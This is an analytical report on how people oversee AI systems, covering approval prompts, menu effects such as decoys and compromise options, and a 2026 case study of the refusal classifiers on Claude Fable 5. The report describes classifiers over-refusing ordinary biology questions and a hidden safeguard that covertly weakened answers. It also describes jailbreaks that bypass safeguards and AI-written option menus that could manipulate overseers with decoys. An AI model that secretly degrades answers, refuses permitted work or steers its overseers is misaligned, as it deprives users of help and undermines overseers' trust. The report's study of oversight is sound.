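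Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and want companies to use it for decisions that need human judgment, not for answering more prompts. An agent could work freely within stated limits, finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. At a consequential step, the interface could make the user think, for instance by asking what assumption the approval depends on. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike this friction.

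In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. People who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, though the workshops didn't establish that they caught more errors that way.

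An experiment with everyday users was less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved eight safe actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for the participant to decide. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

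| | Every action | Model filters first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten without removing any that mattered. Yet people who saw ten prompts blocked no more of the overreaching actions than people who saw 18. This shows that cutting prompts is not enough to make people refuse the overreaching actions they are still asked about. It doesn't rule out a benefit for a developer who faces hundreds of prompts, since 18 in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

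The standing rules did worst. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually said yes. Yan added some participants to this group alone after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed a little. Approval also depended on the action. Among people who saw every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. The call was an overreach only because nobody had requested it, and many sensible people would welcome it.

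These users refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were different, but the wording of the prompts may also have contributed, because Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Coding agents often show only a raw command, and a command to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

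Companies could also judge oversight by how many planted errors reviewers catch instead of by the approval rate, since a 97% approval rate cannot show whether reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest running such tests occasionally, as Anthropic did with its testers. They warn that an employer could use the tests to surveil its staff, but the tests would still help identify inattentive reviewers.

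### Adjustable safety filters

Permission prompts require repeated decisions from the overseer, while developers using Google's or Microsoft's safety filters usually have to choose a setting only once, if at all. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for recent Gemini models. Microsoft's Azure service grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Its filters block medium and above by default, and developers need Microsoft's approval to switch them off.

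Neither default is good evidence of what developers want. Someone who keeps Google's filters off may have tested the alternatives or may never have opened the settings page. Leaving them off is also convenient, because the filters then can't block paying customers' harmless questions. On Azure, only customers who want to turn the filters off have to apply, much as Chileans who wanted to opt out of organ donation needed a notarised statement. If few customers run Azure without filters, some of the others may have wanted to but found the form too much trouble, or applied and been rejected.

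Google's change of default doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because it came with models that Google considered safer in themselves. If harmful answers had become more or less common afterwards, the totals wouldn't have shown whether the filter or the model was responsible. A developer could measure the filter's effect for one product by running the same model on the same requests with the filter on and off.

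Google can distinguish developers who wrote "Off" into their code from those who got it by leaving the setting out, which is harder for an employer with a savings plan to do. Counting the two groups separately would show how much of the apparent demand for unfiltered models comes from developers who never asked for them.

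## How the number and mix of options change what is chosen

Both the number and the mix of options on a menu can change what people choose. People who never open the settings page keep the default, but those who do open it choose from what it offers. Google's safety filters alone allow 1,024 combinations.

### Jam, chocolates and an average of zero

In the best-known experiment on choice overload, published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store and displayed either six exotic jams or 24. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them used the coupon, compared with 30% of those who came to the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from a set of six or a set of 30. Those who chose from 30 were less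 satisfied with their chocolate (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3). Only 12% of them then took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe a repeat of the jam experiment in a German supermarket, with 504 participants, that found no sign of overload. They then combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large sets 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive values mean overload and negative values mean people did better with more choice.

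*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found choice overload. It was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. Once the analysis accounted for these four conditions, the overall effect was significant.

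Both analyses can be right, because an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Some of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined had tested people under two conditions:

| Options | First condition | Effect | Second condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | People had an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 | People had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
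| 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute described | −0.12 | Six attributes described | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Four attributes described | −0.28 | Nine attributes described | 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These experiments were small, and the last row compares two groups of 21 people. But all the differences fit the conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified.

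*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) offers a mathematical explanation in which satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls. The turning point differs between people and situations. If novices are happiest with 10 options and experts with 30, an experiment comparing six options with 24 would find overload among novices, while experts would prefer the larger set. Comparing three options with nine would show that both groups prefer more.

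If this is right, experiments should disagree most when the set sizes they compare are close to the usual turning points. Zhang and Xu found this pattern in the published results and show that it could not arise if more options were simply good for some people and bad for others. But their evidence is indirect, because each experiment compared only two set sizes.

Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that choosing from a long menu is easy if one option is obviously best or if most are clearly inferior. A Pareto frontier therefore meets one of the conditions for overload by definition, since no option on it dominates any other. That alone isn't enough to cause overload. The settings of a single threshold can form a frontier, but they have a natural order, so someone who finds one setting too strict can ignore all the stricter ones. A frontier that trades off safety, privacy, cost and speed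 has no such order, which makes it more like the pencils with six attributes.

Overseers also usually have to explain their decisions. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* (2009), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd tested possible causes of choice overload in three studies with 598 participants. According to *The Psychologist*, most of the experiments found no overload, and the only factor that increased it was having to justify the choice. A review board that asks for written reasons may therefore want a shorter list of options than someone choosing privately.

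### How neighbouring options affect a choice

The mix of options can affect an overseer's choice even when there are only three. The table below takes settings A and B from the screening example, in which 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and adds a looser setting, L, and a stricter one, S.

| | L | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 70% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
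| Harmful requests missed | 300 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 4,995 | 39,960 | 149,850 |
| Extra wrongful blocks per miss prevented, compared with the setting to the left | | 20 | 388 | 12,210 |

In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle. The middle option is easy to defend because nobody can call it extreme, but which option is in the middle depends on what else is on the menu. Adding L to a menu of A and B makes A the compromise, while adding S instead makes B the compromise. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, System B was the middle of three options, so some people may have chosen it for that reason.

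Neighbouring options also affect whether a tradeoff looks reasonable. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates this with three cars. The first does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second does 35 and costs $35,000, and the third does 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, which looks cheap beside the $7,000 for the one extra mile per gallon from the third. In the same way, 388 wrongful blocks per miss prevented looks low on a menu that includes S, where the next step adds 12,210 per miss prevented, and high on a menu that includes L, where the previous step adds 20. But whether B is better than A does not depend on the other settings.

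The *decoy effect*, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, can occur when a menu gains an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose someone adds setting X, which catches 98% of harmful requests and blocks 8% of harmless ones. B is better than X on both measures, while A blocks fewer harmless requests but also catches fewer harmful ones. Adding X should make no difference to the choice between A and B, but in experiments of this kind, people often become more likely to choose the option that the decoy resembles, which here is B. One explanation is that X widens the range of wrongful blocks, so B's 4% no longer looks like the worst figure.

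Decoys often fail when people can see or taste the options. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies with products such as drinks, fruit, films and hotel rooms. The decoy never significantly helped the option it resembled, and sometimes hurt it. When they added a spring water with an off-putting name, the share of people who chose the ordinary spring water fell from 70% to 52%.

In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, with the probabilities shown either as numbers or as shaded areas on a wheel. Some people also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507. With numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. With wheels, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second experiment with different sums gave the same pattern. The format itself also seems to matter, since even without the decoy,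 more people chose the $516 gamble when they saw wheels than when they saw numbers.

Other researchers have also struggled to produce the effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts, of which only 11 produced a reliable effect. In response to such findings, Huber and colleagues argued that a decoy should not be expected to work if people already have strong preferences or can't easily see that it is inferior. Rath and colleagues report that a 2021 experiment with films avoided both problems and still found no effect, though they suspect that some failed decoys were not truly inferior to just one of the options.

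These failures are less reassuring for AI than for shops, because reports on AI systems usually describe the options as rows of numbers, the format in which decoys work best. A program can easily remove decoys from such a report by deleting every setting that another setting dominates. But it would keep both L and S, since nothing dominates them, so it would not prevent the compromise effect.

### Choosing one point from dozens

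A developer who tests a classifier at 40 thresholds may have 40 settings on the frontier. An overseer can choose among them by stating preferences beforehand, looking at the full set, or searching step by step.

To state preferences beforehand, an overseer decides how many times as bad a miss is as a wrongful block, then uses that ratio to pick the setting. Of the four settings in the table, L is best if a miss is less than 20 times as bad, A between 20 and 388 times, B between 388 and 12,210 times, and S above that. Someone who thinks the ratio is about 1,000 should choose B, which would still be best if the true ratio were 500 or 2,000, so the estimate need not be precise. The menu can't influence a ratio the overseer wrote down before seeing it. But many people have no ratio in mind, and may reject the result when they learn that it means blocking 39,960 harmless requests.

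When the overseer sees the full set of options, nobody else has decided what to leave out. This works well for a single threshold, where the overseer can move a slider and watch the two error counts change. The full set is less suitable for a frontier with several goals because it is more likely to overload the overseer.

A step-by-step search replaces one large choice with several small ones. The overseer might first decide whether preventing one more miss is worth 388 more wrongful blocks. If it is, they can rule out setting A and everything looser. If each question splits the remaining settings in half, six questions are enough to choose among 40. The first question could influence the later answers, so a careful overseer might repeat the search from a different starting point to check that it reaches the same setting.

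Somebody often shortens the list of options before the overseer chooses. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that software should help people narrow the options to a manageable number, then show the evidence for and against each one and the tradeoffs between them, without recommending any. He intends this for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider, which would include most decisions about releasing a model. He does not test the approach in the paper.

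Shortening the list of options can increase harm even if the overseer is perfectly consistent. Suppose an overseer counts each wrongful block as one unit of harm and each miss as 1,000. Setting B then has a total of 49,960 units. If the shortlist contains only L, A and S, the overseer will choose A, the best of the three, but its total is 104,995 units, more than twice that of B.

An overseer who tends to choose the middle option is even easier to steer. They will tend to pick A from a shortlist of L, A and B, but B from a shortlist of A, B and S, so their choice depends on whether the person who wrote the list left out S or L. The overseer can guard against this by asking for the nearest omitted settings on either side of the one they favour.

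Another shortcut is to choose the point where the curve bends most, on the theory that gains beyond it require much larger sacrifices. One way to find the bend is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and take the point furthest above it. Suppose a chart runs from L to S, with the share of harmless requests blocked on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests caught on the vertical axis. On an ordinary scale, A lies above the line by 64% of the chart's height and B by 71%, so the bend is at B. On a logarithmic horizontal scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, A lies above the line by 35% and B by 23%, so the bend is at A.

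Either scale is reasonable for values from 0.1% to 15%, but changing the scale moves the recommendation from B to A even though the error rates are the same. The bend is therefore a poor reason to prefer either setting, unless the overseer has reason to think it reflects how bad each error is relative to the other.

### Pilots who considered only the top of the list

Experienced professionals also take shortcuts with long lists. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots three emergencies each in a flight simulator. The pilots used a table of nearby airports on a tablet to choose where to divert. Eight pilots had only the table. For another eight, a scoring program sorted the table and recommended up to three airports. For a third group, the program made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at each airport in colour, before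 and during the emergency. The fourth group had these highlights before the emergency and recommendations once it began.

Some pilots considered only the first few airports in the table, and some only the first. After an engine failure, all eight pilots in the recommendations group considered the first few, as did five of the eight who had only the table. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots tended to look only at the first airport. This was often sensible, since the patient needed a hospital quickly and the table listed the closest airports first unless the program had re-sorted it. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including almost everyone without AI help.

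The third emergency showed the danger of marking one option as recommended. The destination, Hamburg, closed about an hour before landing, and the AI recommended Hanover. It did not account for traffic, although many other planes would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the data in the table, but six of the eight pilots in the recommendations group chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the table.

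Four pilots in the group with highlights alone chose Hanover in this way, as did three in the group with both kinds of help. Neither figure differs significantly from the one pilot in the table-only group, but groups of eight are too small to rule out a real difference. Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options, and two of these three were the only ones in that group who thought of traffic.

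The colours also affected some pilots. The program marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, even though Berlin was a better choice than Hanover. Many pilots considered the wet runway harmless but found the red hard to ignore. A safety report that colours some error rates red could have a similar effect on a review board, wherever its designer set the threshold for red.

Several pilots suggested setting their own criteria before seeing any recommendations. Others wanted the system to withhold its recommendation until they had reached a decision, and one compared this to a captain who lets the first officer speak first. In experiments Miller describes, designs like these slightly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them least.

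### Menus written by an AI model

When an overseer asks a language model to turn 40 test results into a short list of settings, the model decides which settings to include, what order to put them in and whether to mark one as recommended. In the study of pilots, the better airports were still in the table, so a pilot who distrusted the recommendation could find them. But if a model leaves out a setting, the overseer may never learn that it exists.

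In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Under their definition, a menu that included setting X as a decoy to make B look better would be manipulative, even if every number in it were true. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. If developers trained a model on approvals, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, it might learn to write menus with decoys without anyone intending it to.

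Models can also be sensitive to wording and order. For *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev, a model that chooses between options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. In a classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option every time when the outcomes were described as gains, and 97% of the time when they were described as losses. The same change of wording affected the students in the original disease problem far more.

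The wording changed Jev's probabilities much more than its choices. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev assigned to the risky option by about 34 percentage points, and its average confidence fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. Software that asks a human to review any decision with a confidence below 50% would usually send the loss version to a person and act on the gain version automatically, even though the choice was almost always the same. The effect of the wording is also hard to predict, since in a rewritten version of the problem, the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points.

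The order of the options also changed some of Jev's choices. In one task, it chose between a programme that eliminated one risk and an equally costly programme that prevented more harm overall. It chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that programme was listed second, but in 65.6% when it was listed first. Jev's choices in this task shifted towards the option listed second, so a user who assumed that models favour the first option would have corrected in the wrong direction.

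A good result on a famous problem is weak evidence that a model will handle a new one well. Imperatrice and colleagues also asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the well-known version correctly in all 500 responses but got a reworded version wrong in all 500.

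Jev doesn't write menus, but Imperatrice and colleagues cite evidence of similar problems in language models that write text. Reordering multiple-choice options can change the models' answers, and GPT-3.5 showed an attribute-framing effect. Models that judge other models' work can also be influenced by the order they see it in, and some prefer their own output. A second model checking a menu may therefore add little if it shares the first one's biases.

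A better test is to have the model produce the shortlist several times, changing the order of the settings each time and describing them in some runs by the harmful requests they catch and in others by those they miss. If a setting makes the list in only some runs, the presentation may be responsible. When the error rates and the share of harmful requests are known, an ordinary program can also make the list without a language model. It can delete every dominated setting and show the range of cost ratios, if any, for which each remaining setting is best.

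## Claude Fable 5: setting and resetting a refusal threshold in 2026

Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose a particular refusal threshold. Anthropic did so several times in the summer of 2026, as it tightened and loosened the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It also published figures on how often the safeguards triggered, but these counted different things, and someone who read only one could badly misjudge how often the system refused harmless requests.

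### A deliberately broad launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with new safeguards, because it considered the underlying model too capable at hacking and advanced biology to offer to the public without them. A small group of organisations that defend important software received the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Fable 5 came with classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the app told the user. Anthropic said in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, used the phrase "deliberately more conservative" in Axios'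 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

The biology setting was especially broad. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could do more real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want its help with dangerous research. The alternative to the broad block was to delay the launch for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

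Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the equivalent choice for cybersecurity. Some requests are clearly harmless, some are clearly harmful, and others are ambiguous, such as a request to find security flaws in a program, which defenders or attackers might make. The classifier blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a safety margin of probably harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

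The margin has two purposes. Classifiers misjudge some requests, and a wide margin still blocks a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is. The margin also helps against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A weak jailbreak may work only for requests close to the boundary, and with a wide margin, those requests are probably harmless.

In July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intended to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. It intended to allow harmless uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, overlapped with the safety margin, and Anthropic said it still blocked "a large fraction" of them.

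These categories affect what counts as a false positive. Suppose a security professional hired to attack a company's own network asks the model for help. The request is harmless, so blocking it is a false positive in the sense used so far. But Anthropic means to block such requests, and its post on biology defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, so by that definition this block is not a false positive. Anthropic's statements about false positives may therefore leave out some of the people with the best reasons to want the model's help.

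### What a fallback costs the user

A fallback justifies a lower threshold under the cost rule because it reduces the harm of a false positive. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results that roughly indicate how much lower the threshold can be.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 succeeded on 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a fallback, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks like these, a fallback to Opus 4.8 lowers the user's chance of success by 7 percentage points, while a refusal lowers it by all 22.8. By this measure, a fallback is about 31% as bad for the user as a refusal. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a refusal, the threshold should be 1% when the system refuses and about 0.3% when it falls back.

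The loss can be smaller on other work. Vals AI, an independent testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the classifiers flagged, and 56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The change in scoring moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

The lower threshold also depends on the weaker model being of little use to attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports Fable 5's safety tests, says that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks when the classifiers are on. An attacker whose requests all fall back to Opus 4.8 therefore gains nothing over using it directly.

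The size of the saving also depends on how people reach the model. Many developers use an API, which lets their own software send requests to Fable 5. The system blocks a flagged API request and gives a reason, and Anthropic leaves it to developers to set up a fallback. A false positive is worse for a developer who hasn't done so. If the same threshold applies everywhere, it can't be right both for that developer and for someone using the app.

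### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. This safeguard made Fable 5 less effective at such requests, for instance by modifying the prompt, instead of switching them to Opus 4.8, and the user was not told. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original description, in which Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

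The description was in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. The launch post's section on classifiers listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to inform users of every fallback. Someone who read only that section could reasonably have believed all the new safeguards were visible.

Anthropic said it made the rule because it didn't want to help other developers build dangerous systems faster when they might not have safeguards to match. Many researchers thought the rule was unfair or self-serving. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use the model for its own frontier research, which would increase the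 imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic reversed the policy by 10 June, the day after the launch. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and began visibly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting these requests altogether.

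Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the safeguard. If the system announces every block, an attacker can reword a request until it gets through. A visible classifier therefore has to block a wider range of requests than a hidden one, and Anthropic warned that making this one visible would mean more false positives.

A hidden safeguard also affects users whose answers it doesn't change. thezvi argues that if users know the system may secretly weaken some answers, they will suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. thezvi thinks a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often would do less damage.

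Out of a million requests, the hidden safeguard would weaken 300 answers, and a visible one that triggered ten times as often would cause 3,000 fallbacks. If people worry about 3% of requests, as thezvi supposes, that makes 30,000 worries. If each worry is a tenth as bad as a fallback, the worries alone do as much harm as all 3,000 fallbacks. The 300 weakened answers add to that harm, and each may be worse than a fallback, because the user may rely on a poor answer without knowing that a better one was possible.

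Outsiders also could not check the 0.03% estimate because the safeguard was hidden. According to thezvi, many people on social media were confident that the real rate was far higher. Visible fallbacks let users report mistakes, and Anthropic asked for these reports to help it adjust the classifiers.

### The government's order and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

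Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could produce the same results. It doubted that any developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore stop almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

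The government's reasons are public only through Anthropic's account, but there is a good case for acting quickly on such a report. Anthropic itself had said that people could use the model to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. In a brief initial test, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials could restore access later but could not undo a successful attack. As in the Challenger teleconference, much depended on the burden of proof. Anthropic thought a recall needed evidence of more than a narrow bypass, but the order took the models offline while people were still assessing the evidence.

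The order was also much less targeted than a classifier. It left customers with weaker models for all their work, including the great majority of sessions, in which no safeguard had triggered.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked the technique behind the order "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers only uses of that technique, but a hurried reader might take it to mean that the classifier stops over 99% of all attacks. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

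The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more, so its customers had a figure only for the benefit of the change.

The benefit may also be small, because Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could produce the results in the Amazon report. If that's right, sending such requests to Opus 4.8 prevents little harm, while programmers are worse off each time the classifier flags ordinary work. The stricter classifier could still be worthwhile if the technique would also have worked on more dangerous tasks. It may also have helped persuade the government to lift the order, which would have justified many false positives for Anthropic and most of its users. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the classifier but doesn't describe it as a condition for lifting the order.

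### Four refusal rates with four denominators

Four figures for how often Fable 5's safeguards triggered date from its original release or describe its original classifiers. They range from 0.03% to 36%.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Which safeguards | What someone might conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in early use | Visible classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation | Few people will notice the safeguards |
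| About 0.03% | Traffic, as estimated by Anthropic | The hidden safeguard on AI development | The safeguard hardly matters |
| About 8% | Tasks in an independent index of AI ability | Visible classifiers, mostly on science questions | One job in twelve goes to a weaker model |
| 36% | 120 exam questions from eight subjects | Visible classifiers, almost entirely on biology, chemistry and medicine | The model is useless for students |

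The first figure comes from Anthropic's launch post, which reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. An affected session counts only once, however many of its requests fall back. If every session has 20 requests, a fallback rate of 5% of sessions could mean anything from 0.25% of requests, if one request falls back in each affected session, to 5%, if all of them do.

An average over all sessions also hides differences between users. Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, while only 1% of other sessions do. The overall rate is then 4.96%, still under 5%, even though biologists can hardly use the model. So Anthropic's figure is consistent with both biologists' complaints and most programmers seldom noticing the safeguards.

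The 0.03% figure covers only the hidden safeguard, not biology or hacking. Anthropic gave it as a share of traffic, which could mean requests, sessions or the amount of text. It isn't directly comparable with the 5%, so the two figures don't show that the visible safeguards triggered about 170 times as often. The share of organisations affected is also a weak guide to how much the people concerned were affected, because a laboratory that develops language models could have had much of its work weakened even if most companies were unaffected.

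The 8% figure comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index combines ten tests of AI ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. The index is meant to measure ability on economically useful work, so its share of science questions may differ from that of everyday requests. A test with more science would give a higher rate. The safeguards affected about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

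An overall score can hide a very high refusal rate in one subject. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 38 points. Those points come from questions that the system refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 38% of that set. A medical school choosing a model would need to consider these refusals, even though a bank could reasonably ignore them.

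The highest figure comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by one person. It used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
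| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Unlike the other three figures, the 36% is close to an actual false-positive rate, because the questions were all ordinary exam questions. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. But the figure depends on which subjects the tester chose. It would have been 0% with only mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and 100% with only high-school biology.

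The tester chose the subjects to compare questions far from any dangerous topic with questions near one. This comparison shows where a classifier makes mistakes, but an average over the chosen subjects doesn't show how often typical users will encounter one. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, or 72%. If such questions made up 3% of a service's requests and the classifiers blocked nothing else, they would block about 2% of all requests. The test results are therefore consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions.

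One of the test's stated key findings is that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 on virology, a gap that could easily be chance. The high rate in biology is more convincing, especially since Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifiers blocked no computer security questions, but this doesn't mean that the cybersecurity classifier seldom made mistakes, because exam questions test knowledge and programmers complained mostly about requests to work on code.

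In this test, a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several agents. The test ran through Claude Code, where other evaluators found that the system switched models automatically, so the errors may come from the version used or how the tester ran it. Counting blocks does not distinguish those that halt a job from those that lead to a slightly weaker answer.

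An overseer deciding whether the launch setting was too strict would need to know what share of harmless requests was flagged in each subject, each subject's share of all requests, and what happens to a flagged request. A biologist could tell from the rate for biology whether the model was usable, and the overseer could multiply each subject's rate by its share of requests to find the effect on the whole service.

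### The August change in biology

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework benefited most. Fable 5 still handed over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, but by then they went to the newer Opus 5.

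Anthropic has described the same 85% reduction in different ways. In August it counted biology-related fallbacks of all kinds. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, reported that the classifier triggers 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions for medical or biology questions. A drug researcher who read Axios' version might expect a large improvement, then find that the system treated most of their professional questions as before.

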